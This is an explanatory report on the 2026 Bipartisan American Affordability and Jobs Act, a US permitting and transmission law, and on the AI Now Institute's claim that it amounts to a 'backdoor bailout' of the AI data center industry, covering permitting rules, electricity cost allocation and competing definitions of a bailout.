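# The AI Now Institute's statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

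## What is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act?

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA) is a US federal law that changes how the government reviews energy and infrastructure projects, and how the country plans and pays for long-distance power lines. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the AI Now Institute, a US research institute critical of large technology companies, had urged Congress to reject the bill, calling it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute objected that the bill would let federal law override local, state and Tribal authority, and that it would speed up the growth of data centers in exchange for token protection of electricity customers.

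Those charges are hard to judge without some idea of how the United States approves big projects and who pays for them. Most of the rules involved are older than the AI industry.

### Data centers and the demand for power

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software. Banks and retailers have relied on data centers for decades, but AI has increased how much electricity one site can use. Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterward takes more chips. These chips draw far more power than ordinary servers, and nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the cooling equipment needs power too. The largest new sites need a gigawatt or more, about the output of one nuclear reactor.

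This followed a period, from the mid-2000s to about 2020, in which American electricity use hardly grew. In a January 2026 speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Permitting Reform* (2026), Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, told the Senate that the consulting firm Grid Strategies expected demand to rise 32 percent by 2030. New factories and electric cars account for part of the growth. Data centers differ in how quickly they add demand, because a company can build one in about two years, while the power plants and lines to serve it usually take much longer. Heinrich gave the example of a 3.5-gigawatt wind farm in the Southwest with a 550-mile transmission line, for which permitting began more than 17 years before the power flowed. Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, often with gas turbines. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power.

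### Permits and environmental review

Permitting means the government reviews and approvals a project needs before it can be built. No single federal permit covers everything. A developer needs federal approval only where a project affects something that a federal law protects or a federal agency controls, so a project may need no federal approvals or a dozen.

Filling a wetland, for instance, requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act. Section 401 of that law also lets the affected state or Tribe approve, refuse or set conditions on the project. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult federal wildlife officials if its decision might harm a protected species. The National Historic Preservation Act requires a similar consultation about historic places, including places that matter to Tribes. A power line across federal land needs a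 right-of-way from the agency that manages the land.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies on top of all these. Since 1970 it has made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them, and granting a permit to a private company can count as such an action. The depth of the study varies:

- For routine kinds of action that normally do no significant harm, the agency applies a "categorical exclusion" and skips the detailed study.
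- Where the effects are uncertain, it writes an environmental assessment.
- Where it expects significant effects, it writes a full environmental impact statement, which can run to hundreds of pages and take years.

NEPA does not require the agency to choose the cleaner option. NEPA itself does not stop officials from approving a mine they find would ruin a valley, provided they properly studied its environmental effects first.

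NEPA's force came from the courts. Before the Act, opponents had six years to challenge a NEPA study under the general law on suing federal agencies, according to *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against the bill by the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026). A judge who found the study inadequate could set the permit aside until the agency redid the study. The Supreme Court had already limited these challenges in 2025, when it told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a Utah railway, to defer to agencies on what a study has to cover.

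How much this affects a data center depends on the site. NEPA does not apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal permit and takes no federal money, but it may well apply to the gas pipeline or power line that supplies it.

### Who decides where things go

Cities and counties use zoning and building permits to decide where most data centers can be built. State agencies require their own approvals, such as air permits for backup generators, and Tribes decide what can be built on their own land. Because the decision is mostly local, a county can also pass a data center moratorium, a law that pauses approval or construction.

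Transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances, works differently. Each state on the route normally has to approve its own stretch, so a single state can stop a line that its neighbors want. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, wholesale power sales and gas pipelines, but it has had little say over where power lines go. In 2005 Congress gave it a "backstop" power to approve certain lines that states had held up, but that power has had almost no effect in practice. For interstate gas pipelines, FERC approves the whole route itself. This difference partly explains why Democrats who wanted more wind and solar power on the grid came to favor a stronger federal role in deciding where lines go, though they might have resisted such a role on other subjects.

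### How costs reach an electricity bill

A household's electric bill covers the electricity, the long-distance lines and the local wires. When a utility builds a line or a substation, it recovers the cost from its customers over decades, plus a profit that regulators allow. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the charges for interstate transmission, and state utility commissions oversee the retail rates that households and businesses pay.

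Cost allocation rules determine which customers pay for new equipment. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a substation and a line for one data center. If the rules spread the cost evenly over a million ratepayers (people who pay an electricity bill), each owes $200 plus a share of the financing costs and the utility's profit. If the rules assign the whole amount to the data center, the other ratepayers owe nothing, unless the company closes the site early or never finishes it and someone else has to cover the remainder.

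Even a perfect rule for equipment costs would not address the price of electricity itself. In regions where power plants sell into a competitive wholesale market, a very large new buyer pushes up the price for everyone until new plants open. On a grid with spare capacity, however, a large customer that pays its full share spreads the fixed costs over more sales, which may lower other people's bills. So a promise that data centers will "pay their fair share" can mean several things, depending on which costs the speaker means to include.

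### The bill and its seven titles

Four senators introduced the bill, S. 5653, on 30 September 2026. They lead the two Senate committees with authority over the subject. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, chairs the Environment and Public Works Committee, and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is its senior Democrat. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, chairs the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and Heinrich is its senior Democrat.

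The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, summarized the bill section by section in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). Division A held four titles from the environment committee, and Division B held three from the energy committee.

| Title | What it does |
|---|---|
| A-I: National Environmental Policy Act | Reduces the number of federal actions that need a NEPA study, sets deadlines for the rest and limits lawsuits over them. |
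| A-II: Clean Water Act | Changes how states and Tribes certify projects, how the Army Corps permits work in wetlands and how opponents may sue. |
| A-III: Endangered Species Act | Puts a timeline on wildlife consultations and lets states take over responsibility for them. |
| A-IV: Project Certainty | Restricts the federal government's power to suspend, revoke or reopen permits it has already granted, and gives developers remedies in court. |
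| B-I: Electric Transmission | Changes how the country plans, approves and pays for power lines, and assigns data centers the cost of the grid upgrades they require. |
| B-II: Energy Permitting | Eases leasing and permitting for geothermal, hydropower, mining and other energy projects, chiefly on federal land and offshore. |
| B-III: Historic Preservation | Gives reviews of a project's effect on historic places a defined scope and a deadline. |

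In November, the sponsors moved their text into H.R. 2347, an unrelated House bill on the taxation of damages for sexual abuse, which is why the Act carries a House number. Their replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, kept all seven titles and added two more to Division A, one on nuclear licensing and the other on wildfire emissions and the cleanup of polluted land. The original tax measure remained as a short Division C. The sponsors also edited the existing titles. The ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* lists more than a page of changes to Project Certainty alone.

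Judging by its section headings, data centers are a small part of the bill. Only the transmission title has headings that refer to them, one for a "Data Center Community Assistance Program" and another for collecting data on "computational load entities". The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supported the bill, described its main focus as energy infrastructure in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) and said transport and housing would also benefit. But the headings are weak evidence of how much the bill would help data centers, because a faster permit for a gas pipeline helps a data center that the pipeline supplies, whether or not the law mentions one.

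### From the 2024 bill to the September deal

Congress had been trying to pass a similar bill for years. In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia, and John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Energy Permitting Reform Act. Trade associations for both the renewable industry and the oil and gas industry endorsed it, Inside Climate News reported in *As Congress Takes a New Swing at Bipartisan Permitting Reform*. The Senate energy committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it.

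Next, in July 2025, Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the SPEED Act in the House with Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, to speed up NEPA reviews and limit legal challenges to them (Washington Examiner, *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects*). Within days, Capito and Whitehouse argued together on the Senate floor for reform (Congressional Record, *Permitting Reform*, 2025). By then, the two parties' committee leaders were drafting their own Senate bill.

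The SPEED Act passed the House in December 2025 with only 11 Democratic votes. The energy news site Heatmap attributed the low Democratic support to a late amendment. Republicans opposed to offshore wind had won an exemption that let the administration keep acting against offshore wind projects, and American Clean Power, a leading clean energy trade association, withdrew its support. The bill then stalled in the Senate.

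An order on 22 December 2025 to halt work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island, interrupted the committee leaders' own talks. Whitehouse gave the project's history to the Senate on 7 January 2026. The developers had spent about $4 billion and finished more than 80 percent of the work when the administration first stopped them. A federal judge let them resume on 22 September 2025, and the administration did not appeal within the 60 days allowed. The December order, which the Interior Department issued a month after that deadline, suspended the project again for 90 days on grounds of national security.

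Whitehouse said that the same justification had already failed in court, though the department's letter cited a newer classified assessment, from November 2025, that outsiders could not check. He and Heinrich paused the talks. Whitehouse did not blame Senate Republicans, and he praised Capito as a partner. He argued that a good bill would be worthless if the administration did not carry out the law faithfully. He also said that AI, cryptocurrency and data companies should "start showing up" and tell people that they wanted permitting reform and equal treatment for every source of power.

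Heinrich's complaint extended beyond one wind farm. He said in the Congressional Record (2026) that since July 2025 the Interior Secretary had to personally approve every wind and solar project on public land, and that this had stalled 22 gigawatts of wind, solar and storage. He said other federal actions were holding up another 116 gigawatts. As conditions for a deal, he wanted the administration to reverse its stop-work orders and approve projects that complied with the law, and he wanted to prevent future administrations of either party from using permits as a political weapon.

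The talks resumed, but the dispute over wind and solar kept slowing them, Boudreau (2026) reported in *Senators strike bipartisan permitting deal*. In September, Trump offered to ease the holdup on renewable projects to win over Democrats. The negotiators announced an agreement on 28 September, though Whitehouse still wanted "more clarity" on what the White House meant by a return to regular order, according to *Senate negotiators reach deal on permitting text* (Portuondo and Cruz, 2026). The four sponsors introduced the bill two days later.

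### What each party wanted

Republicans mainly wanted faster permitting. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Lee contrasted the Hoover Dam and the Golden Gate Bridge, built in years, with a permitting system that "takes too long and costs too much". The SPEED Act had centered on deadlines for agencies and tighter limits on lawsuits. ClearPath Action, a conservative clean energy group that backed the Senate bill, presents it as building on the SPEED Act and other House-passed bills in its summary, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026).

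Democrats wanted new transmission lines because the best places for wind and solar farms are often far from the cities that would use the electricity. Without new lines, much of that power can't reach customers. Heinrich cited a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimate that expanding transmission could save $270 billion to $490 billion by 2050, with more than $1.50 in savings for each dollar spent. He called this a 150 percent margin, but the net gain is closer to 50 percent. Democrats also wanted data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Heinrich said electricity prices had risen an average of 13 percent since Trump took office, so Democrats could campaign on a promise to make data centers pay.

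Both parties wanted permit certainty because each feared that a president from the other party would block projects it supported. Democrats had Revolution Wind in mind. Heatmap reported that oil and gas executives worried a future Democratic administration would treat their permits as Trump had treated wind permits. President Biden had already canceled the Keystone XL oil pipeline soon after taking office. Early in 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed the FREEDOM Act, which would have barred agencies from halting a fully permitted project except to prevent a clear and immediate harm, and would have compensated companies that lost money. The Project Certainty title is based on the same idea.

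Bookbinder thought it was the worst part of the bill. He granted that the text made renewable projects easier to permit and significantly improved transmission policy. But he argued that it made fossil fuel projects even easier to permit, that it effectively repealed NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, and that Title IV would freeze the terms of a project's permits so that no later government could make them more protective. Because this guarantee would protect both wind farms and gas pipelines from later presidents, how a Democrat saw the bargain depended a good deal on whether protecting wind farms or restricting pipelines seemed more urgent.

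Whitehouse called the bill a compromise and was not yet sure of the other side's good faith. When the sponsors presented it on 30 September, he was still asking how it would stop the administration from blocking wind and solar projects, according to *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (Daly, 2026). The vote had to wait until after the midterm elections. Lee expected the bill to pass in November, in the lame-duck session, when the outgoing Congress still sits.

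## What did the AI Now Institute tell Congress?

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who both study the social effects of technology, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. It is now independent of the university, and its co-executive directors are Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. In *The Data Center Storm*, a set of slides on how to oppose data centers, Finn (2026) wrote that the institute takes no money from corporate donors. Finn, who works at the institute, did not say who funds it.

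The institute both publishes research and campaigns. Finn said its activities include supporting "action on the ground" and finding and using "actionable policy windows". On 19 October 2026 it held a People's AI Assembly in New York with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, spoke there and backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium, according to news items on the institute's *Press* page.

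The AI Now Institute's main concern is the power of a few very large companies. In its *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), it told people who oppose corporate consolidation, economic injustice and authoritarianism that they had to take on the AI industry or lose. In the closing chapter, *A Roadmap for Action*, it described the contest as "a fight about power, not progress". The reasoning in Finn's slides is that the big technology firms control the chips, data and data centers that AI needs, push AI into as many products as they can, and win what Finn called "backdoor deals" on subsidies and energy rates. The institute regards warnings that AI could cause human extinction as unsubstantiated.

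The AI Now Institute also doubts that the country needs so many data centers. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a long guide for organizers and officials, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI infrastructure would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for itself. That is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together took in during 2024. The toolkit also says that developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project. Constellation, a large power company, told investors in May 2025 that this was happening and compared it to a fisherman putting out many lines. Duplicate requests inflate forecasts, but they don't show how much of the demand is real, and the institute's evidence that companies were losing interest in AI dates from 2025. Still, this doubt explains much of the institute's hostility to the bill. The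 sponsors were responding to a shortage of power, but if the institute is right, much of what they wanted to build faster would serve demand that never appears, and someone else would have to pay for it.

### The statement of 13 November

The AI Now Institute published its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) as a PDF, with a summary of about 130 words on its website. The quotations here come from the summary, which contains three numbered claims and a closing appeal. The summary names no section of the bill and cites no studies.

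When the AI Now Institute made its statement, the bill's text had been public for six weeks. The midterm elections had taken place ten days earlier, on 3 November. The Senate had voted to advance the bill on 9 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *The Senate Advanced a Permitting Bill* (2026), which relied on Reuters. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 six days after the statement, according to Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026).

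In its first claim, the institute called the bill a vote for a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute uses "bailout" more broadly than most people, who would take it to mean public money for a company about to fail. Under the institute's definition, a law could count as a bailout without giving any company money. When it announced an earlier op-ed, the AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business*, it said the government was already bailing out the industry through "regulatory changes and public funds" that would protect companies if private investors pulled back. Finn's slides likewise put deregulation first in a list of ways the bailout was under way, and the toolkit has a page urging federal officials to reject it.

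Second, the institute claimed that the bill "preempts the few levers" that local, state and Tribal authorities have to hold large technology companies accountable. The summary doesn't list those levers.

The third was that the bill "supercharges AI data center expansion in exchange for token ratepayer protections". AI Now thus conceded that the bill gave some protection to people who pay electricity bills, so the disagreement is about how much. Senator Heinrich said after the vote that the bill would "make data centers pay their fair share of electricity and grid costs", Edwards reported.

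The institute then said voters had made their position clear in the elections by "rejecting the AI buildout" and electing representatives who champion data center moratoriums. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Annie Andrews, elected to the Senate from South Carolina, both ran on a moratorium. But neither could vote on the bill in November, because Hinojosa was not joining Congress and Andrews had not yet taken office. The institute was in effect asking members of the outgoing Congress to act as their successors might.

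The institute ended its statement by presenting Congress with a choice between doing "the bidding of Silicon Valley and special interests" and standing with local communities. The summary contains no explicit call to vote no and proposes no amendments, but the institute clearly wanted members to side with the communities. This choice leaves out the new power lines and the protection for wind and solar projects that the Democratic sponsors wanted from the deal. A senator could vote for the bill to get those things without caring about Silicon Valley.

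Other opponents had already made much of this case. On 13 October, 185 groups wrote to congressional leaders against what they called a "back-door deal" to build AI data centers and the fossil fuel plants to power them, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026). The press release named Camden Weber of that center, Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch and Jenna Ruddock of Free Press Action, all of whom the institute had thanked for help with its toolkit. In a memo sent to congressional staff on 12 November, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, the academics Cha and Kircher (2026) argued that the bill would speed up data centers against voters' wishes while doing little or nothing for affordability. The institute's statement came out the next day and also paired electricity bills with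 elections.

### What "preempts" refers to

Preemption means that federal law displaces state or local law. The word was easy to misread in November 2026 because Congress had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing about a different kind of preemption.

That argument was about state laws on AI systems themselves. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking such laws, and Congress later dropped a similar measure from a defense bill. A 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed blocking them again. The institute signed a letter against it, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads. The signers accepted that some of the draft was worthwhile, such as its support for federal standards and worker training, but objected to what they called a "federal ban on state regulation of AI". They said Congress should set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

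BAAJA's titles deal instead with permits, power lines, water, wildlife and historic places, and none of them sets rules for AI models or chatbots. When the institute said the bill "preempts", it was referring to governments' power to influence whether and how someone builds a data center, or the pipeline or power line that supplies one.

The AI Now Institute has treated state AI laws and data center permitting as parts of one problem, and it covers both in a single chapter of its toolkit. In that chapter, the institute asks Congress to protect state AI laws, keep permitting decisions for data centers "firmly under state and local control", and make clear that the president can't use emergency powers to override local zoning. It also warns that the administration was preparing to recommend a national AI law that would include preemption through general permitting reforms. The institute had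 been watching for such a proposal since the winter, so it was likely to see one in BAAJA.

The toolkit also suggests which "levers" the institute had in mind. It includes model wording for a federal law that would stop any federal agency from overriding "state, tribal, territorial, or local land use, water, environmental, or utility review processes". Two parts of BAAJA directly affect these reviews. The Clean Water Act title changes how states and Tribes use their Section 401 power over federally permitted projects, and the transmission title changes who approves power lines. The institute's list also covers zoning, the power that counties use most against data centers, but the summary doesn't say that the bill would displace it.

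Congress can weaken a state's position without preempting any state law, by narrowing a power that a federal statute had given the state. Changes to Section 401 may work that way. A lawyer might therefore reject the word "preempts" for part of the institute's complaint and still agree that states lost some power.

### The data center toolkit

Kate Brennan and Alli Finn wrote the toolkit after consulting dozens of community groups, organizers and technical experts. They released a draft on 3 December 2025 with recommendations for local and state governments, and more than 40 organizations endorsed it. The 2026 version added the federal recommendations, which bear most directly on BAAJA, but the endorsers did not formally review them. Local Progress (2026), a network of local elected officials, adapted the local recommendations into a policy memo for its members in July.

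The AI Now Institute says its aim is "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data center development. It argues that data centers use scarce water and power, pollute the air, raise electricity bills, create few permanent jobs, and cost more in tax breaks than they return. The few states that have done the calculation found they lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they spend on sales tax exemptions for data centers.

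The toolkit's strongest option for towns and counties is a ban, followed by a moratorium of at least 180 days. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned any larger than 12,500 square feet. Where a ban isn't possible, the institute recommends a conditional use permit, which lets a local government attach conditions to a project and withdraw permission if the owner breaks them. It wants penalties that a large company would notice, and calls the $1,000 fine in Benton County, Arkansas, weak.

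At the state level, much of the advice concerns electricity bills. The institute wants any customer able to draw more than 20 megawatts to pay "100 percent" of the cost of serving it. That includes transmission, power plants, the financing of both and the capacity held ready to meet its demand. It also wants protection in case the customer uses less power than planned or leaves:

- A contract of at least 20 years, so that the customer is still paying while the utility recovers its costs.
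- A minimum monthly bill. In Ohio, the utility AEP charges large data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they expect to need, so a site that signed up for 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay as if it had used 85.
- A deposit at the start and a fee for leaving early, which AEP sets at three years of minimum charges.

The institute's evidence that households are subsidizing data centers is uneven. It cites Oregon, where large industrial customers were paying about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid 20. That gap doesn't prove a subsidy. A factory or data center usually costs less to serve per unit, since it takes power at high voltage and needs less of the local network. The better test is whether data centers' payments cover the costs they cause, and the institute recommends independent studies of that question.

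The institute wants Congress to impose a national moratorium on approving and building new data centers until stronger protections are in place. It argues that local action is not enough because a developer who meets resistance in one town can move to the next, and the effects on air and electricity bills still cross the boundary. The toolkit's example is a project by Elon Musk's company xAI that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi.

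### How the Act compares with those demands

BAAJA gives the institute some of what it asked for on costs and information, and goes against it on most questions of permitting.

| The institute's demand | What the Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FERC should stop other customers from paying for power lines that only data centers need. | Directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and grid upgrades, as Edwards reported. | Meets, at least in aim |
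| Federal agencies should collect and publish data centers' energy use. | Provides for data collection on large computing sites and makes utilities report sales to data centers separately. | Meets in part |
| Congress should pause new data centers nationally. | Contains no moratorium. | Ignores |
| Congress should ban secrecy agreements between developers and local governments. | Contains no such ban. | Ignores |
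| Every new data center should need a full environmental impact statement under NEPA. | Reduces the number of federal actions that need a NEPA study. | Contradicts |
| Agencies should be able to suspend or revoke a data center's permits if it hides required information. | Restricts the federal government's power to suspend or revoke permits it has granted. | Contradicts |
| The government should issue no new fossil fuel permits for data centers. | Makes energy projects easier to permit, including fossil fuel projects. | Contradicts |

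The institute's proposals and BAAJA differ most on NEPA. The institute wanted to declare every new data center a "major federal action", which would extend NEPA to the data centers on private land that it does not reach. BAAJA goes in the other direction, and even a bill that left NEPA unchanged would have fallen well short of what the institute asked for.

The institute's goals conflict on permits. It wants more wind and solar power and restored federal funding for community-owned projects. BAAJA's limit on revoking permits would protect those projects, but it would also protect gas pipelines. To speed up permitting, the institute proposes that agencies hire more staff with expertise in renewable energy and environmental review. That might well shorten reviews, but it would not have helped Revolution Wind, which already had its permits when the administration stopped it.

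The institute and the sponsors come closest on the payment rules, yet the institute called them "token". Part of the reason is its higher standard, which covers power plants and early closures as well as grid upgrades. The larger reason is probably that it doesn't regard payment as enough. In the toolkit, it recommends using rules on energy, water and air both to limit the harm a data center does and to restrict construction. The institute had already judged a bargain like BAAJA's in Texas, where a 2025 law made customers of 75 megawatts or more pay transmission fees and other costs up front. It listed the law as an example of making data centers pay, but objected that the same law allowed new gas plants on their sites. Fair payment settles most of the problem for someone who thinks the country needs the data centers, but in the institute's view, even a data center that pays its whole electricity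 bill burns gas and strengthens the companies the institute wants to restrain.

AI Now also defends local power more selectively than its statement suggests. A national moratorium would stop a data center even in a county that wanted one for the tax revenue, and the model clause in the toolkit would protect only state and local rules stricter than the federal ones. Environmental law often works this way, with a federal minimum that states may exceed, so the position is consistent. But it gives much more weight to local governments' power to refuse data centers than to their power to accept them.

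## Is the Act a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry?

The Act is not a bailout in the ordinary sense. None of its titles sets up grants, loans or tax relief for AI companies, and some of the critics who call it a bailout concede that it doesn't openly spend taxpayers' money on them. They use the word more loosely, and whether the Act fits their meaning depends mostly on whether the AI industry needs rescuing.

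### What counts as a bailout

After the US government rescued banks and two carmakers in 2008 and 2009, "bailout" became a term of abuse. *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2016) concludes that people usually use the word to mean help for someone who can't pay their debts. Hardly anyone uses it for the money the government regularly gives to solar panel makers, dairy farmers and universities. The paper defines a bailout as a government payment made so that a company short of cash can pay its creditors, when no existing program entitled the company to the money. Loans and loan guarantees count as payments. Deposit insurance doesn't count as a bailout, because banks pay for it beforehand and accept limits on the risks they take.

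Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, used a broader definition. Writing after hundreds of savings and loan associations had collapsed, Block distinguished open rescues, such as the loan guarantees that saved Chrysler, from less visible help. Special tax breaks and relief from burdensome regulation could also be "bailouts of a sort," but Block required that any bailout be meant to save a company or an industry from collapse. Block called a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers an incentive subsidy because it encourages an activity and a healthy company can claim it as easily as a failing one.

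The AI Now Institute's own definition is close to Block's. The federal part of its toolkit describes a bailout as "financial or other support to a company or industry to prevent its collapse". Deregulation can count as "other support" under this definition, but only if the company or industry is in danger of collapse.

Critics of the industry often drop that requirement and use the word for any government action that lowers the industry's costs or takes over its risks. In *AI's First Bailout*, Vighi (2026) applied it to Jensen Huang's return in November as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The company's board had cited input from senior US officials, and the shares rose 31 percent in a day. Calling a personnel decision a bailout stretches the word to cover almost anything a government does that pleases investors.

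### The argument for calling it one

The critics start from the belief that AI companies have committed more money to construction than their revenue can support. Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI First*, a report for the progressive Climate and Community Institute, that AI tools were bringing in "nowhere near enough revenue" to cover the companies' spending. The AI Now Institute (2026) agrees, calling the AI market "precarious" in slides it prepared for an April webinar.

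Delay makes the shortfall worse. Suppose a developer borrows $5 billion at 8 percent interest to build a data center. It owes $400 million a year in interest whether or not the building has power. If the power line comes two years late, the developer has paid $800 million in interest before it earns anything, and any chips it had already bought are two years older. A faster permit for the line is therefore worth a great deal to the developer and its lenders, even though the government pays neither of them.

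The Act shortens federal reviews and limits lawsuits for many projects that supply power to data centers. Critics argue that Congress is thereby protecting investments that would otherwise have gone bad.

Supporters of permitting reform agree with part of this. In a letter to Congress quoted in Johnson's *Permitting the AI Bubble* (2026), a coalition promised that "faster permitting will mean lower project costs" and that technology companies could build the data centers they needed. The coalition also promised cheaper electricity and more competitive manufacturing. Johnson, who opposes the bill, called the signers front groups for the data center industry. The letter supports the claim that faster permits save developers money, but it gives no reason to think those developers were about to fail.

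The AI Now Institute had argued since at least 2025 that dominant AI companies were seeking both public investment and looser regulation to make their expansion less risky. It pointed to Stargate, a data center venture that OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced with a $100 billion commitment, around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply. Because the announced money was private, Stargate is a better example of the companies' desire to build than of public support. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026) reported on 28 October that House progressives were urging their colleagues to reject federal bailouts for AI companies.

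After the Senate vote, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) made a fuller case in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation, a left-wing magazine. They used Block's distinction to call the bill a covert bailout, meaning one that disguises both its purpose and its beneficiaries. They saw it as the largest in a series of favors from the Trump administration and its allies, and thought the industry wanted it passed before a new Democratic majority arrived in January. They wrote that the bill would help put AI development beyond the reach of market discipline.

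That last claim is hard to reconcile with what a permitting law can do. Market discipline means that a company loses money when it builds something nobody wants. The Act lets a company finish a data center sooner, but the company still loses money if nobody wants it.

*Comments from the Editors* (Raskin 2026), published four days after the institute's statement, called the bill a "regulatory AI bailout". Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former Federal Reserve governor and deputy Treasury secretary, wrote it with Kristina Karlsson. They compared the bill to Congress's loosening of the rules on savings and loan associations, lenders that took deposits and mostly made home loans. Congress loosened those rules in 1980 and 1982, hoping the failing associations would recover. The associations took bigger risks instead, and the eventual rescue cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Raskin and Karlsson regard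 BAAJA as the first phase of a similar sequence, with a financial bailout to follow.

The parallel with savings and loan associations shows how deregulation can lead to an ordinary bailout, but it is a weaker guide to who would pay. The federal government insured deposits at the associations, so it had to cover the losses once the associations' money ran out. It has made no such promise to data center lenders.

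### The federal support that critics count

Much of the bailout argument concerns help that the industry already gets. Critics list many examples but give amounts for few of them.

| Federal support | Who counts it | Amount given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal taxes that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided in 2025 | Yau and colleagues | $50 billion | Leaves the companies more cash for construction |
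| Keeping old coal, oil and gas plants open | Yau and colleagues | $3 billion, if the policy covered every such plant due to close | Keeps power available, at electricity customers' expense |
| A loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant | AI Now Institute | $1 billion | Helps pay for a plant that would supply Microsoft |
| Immediate tax deduction for data center equipment | AI Now Institute | None | Lets companies pay tax later |
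| Financial support proposed in a July 2025 executive order | AI Now Institute | None | Could include loans, guarantees and grants for data centers |
| Exemption of some data center debt from securities rules | Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer | None | Makes the debt easier to package and sell to investors |
| Proposed limits on liability for cybersecurity incidents | Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer | None | Could reduce what AI developers owe after an attack |

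The institute also counts direct federal investment in AI companies, faster adoption of AI by government agencies, and help selling chips and AI systems abroad. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer add government contracts, which they consider a slow injection of cash. A contract pays for something, so it is a subsidy only to the extent that the government overpays or buys what it doesn't need.

The $50 billion in avoided taxes is by far the largest figure, but it is the weakest evidence that anyone is being rescued. Companies owe income tax on profits, so three companies that could avoid that much tax in a year must have been very profitable.

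Some of the saving may also be temporary. A company normally deducts the cost of equipment over several years, but the 2025 tax law allows it to deduct the whole cost at once. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, a company that buys $10 billion of equipment can cut its tax bill by $2.1 billion in the first year, instead of by $420 million a year if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. The total saving is the same, but the company benefits from having the money earlier, much as if the government had given it an interest-free loan.

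The Three Mile Island loan is public credit, but the borrower is Constellation, the plant's owner, and Microsoft benefits as Constellation's customer. The proposals in the executive order come closer to a bailout because they could provide public loans and guarantees for the data centers themselves. Even that support would meet Casey and Posner's definition of a bailout only if the borrower were in financial trouble.

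None of the support in the table comes from BAAJA. Most of it existed before the Senate voted and would have remained if the bill had failed. The critics have good evidence that the federal government helps the AI industry in many ways, but whether this law is a bailout is a separate question.

### What the Act gives AI companies

The Act mainly changes permits, lawsuits, leases and the rules for power lines. Its one tax division concerns damages for sexual abuse. The transmission title includes a "Data Center Community Assistance Program", whose name suggests that it helps the places that host data centers, not the companies that own them. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, who had reason to point out any payment to AI companies, acknowledged that the bill had "no explicit language" making taxpayers bail those companies out, but added that "there doesn't really need to be".

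The companies still get something valuable. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, described the bill's passage as a major boost for the AI boom. Some of the bill's supporters had said that it wouldn't help data centers at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejected both that claim and the view that the bill was an "unqualified gift" to the industry. Other supporters replied to critics that the bill penalizes data centers, because it makes them protect other customers from higher electricity bills. That doesn't settle whether the bill is a bailout, because a company can gain more from an earlier connection than it loses by paying for the equipment, and government bailouts often come with conditions.

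The Act's Project Certainty title also takes over one kind of risk by protecting developers and their lenders against a change of government. A bailout usually protects them against business failure. If a developer builds a data center and no customer rents it, the Act doesn't pay the mortgage. Even if a developer won money in court over a canceled permit, the payment would compensate for the government's action, not for a bad investment.

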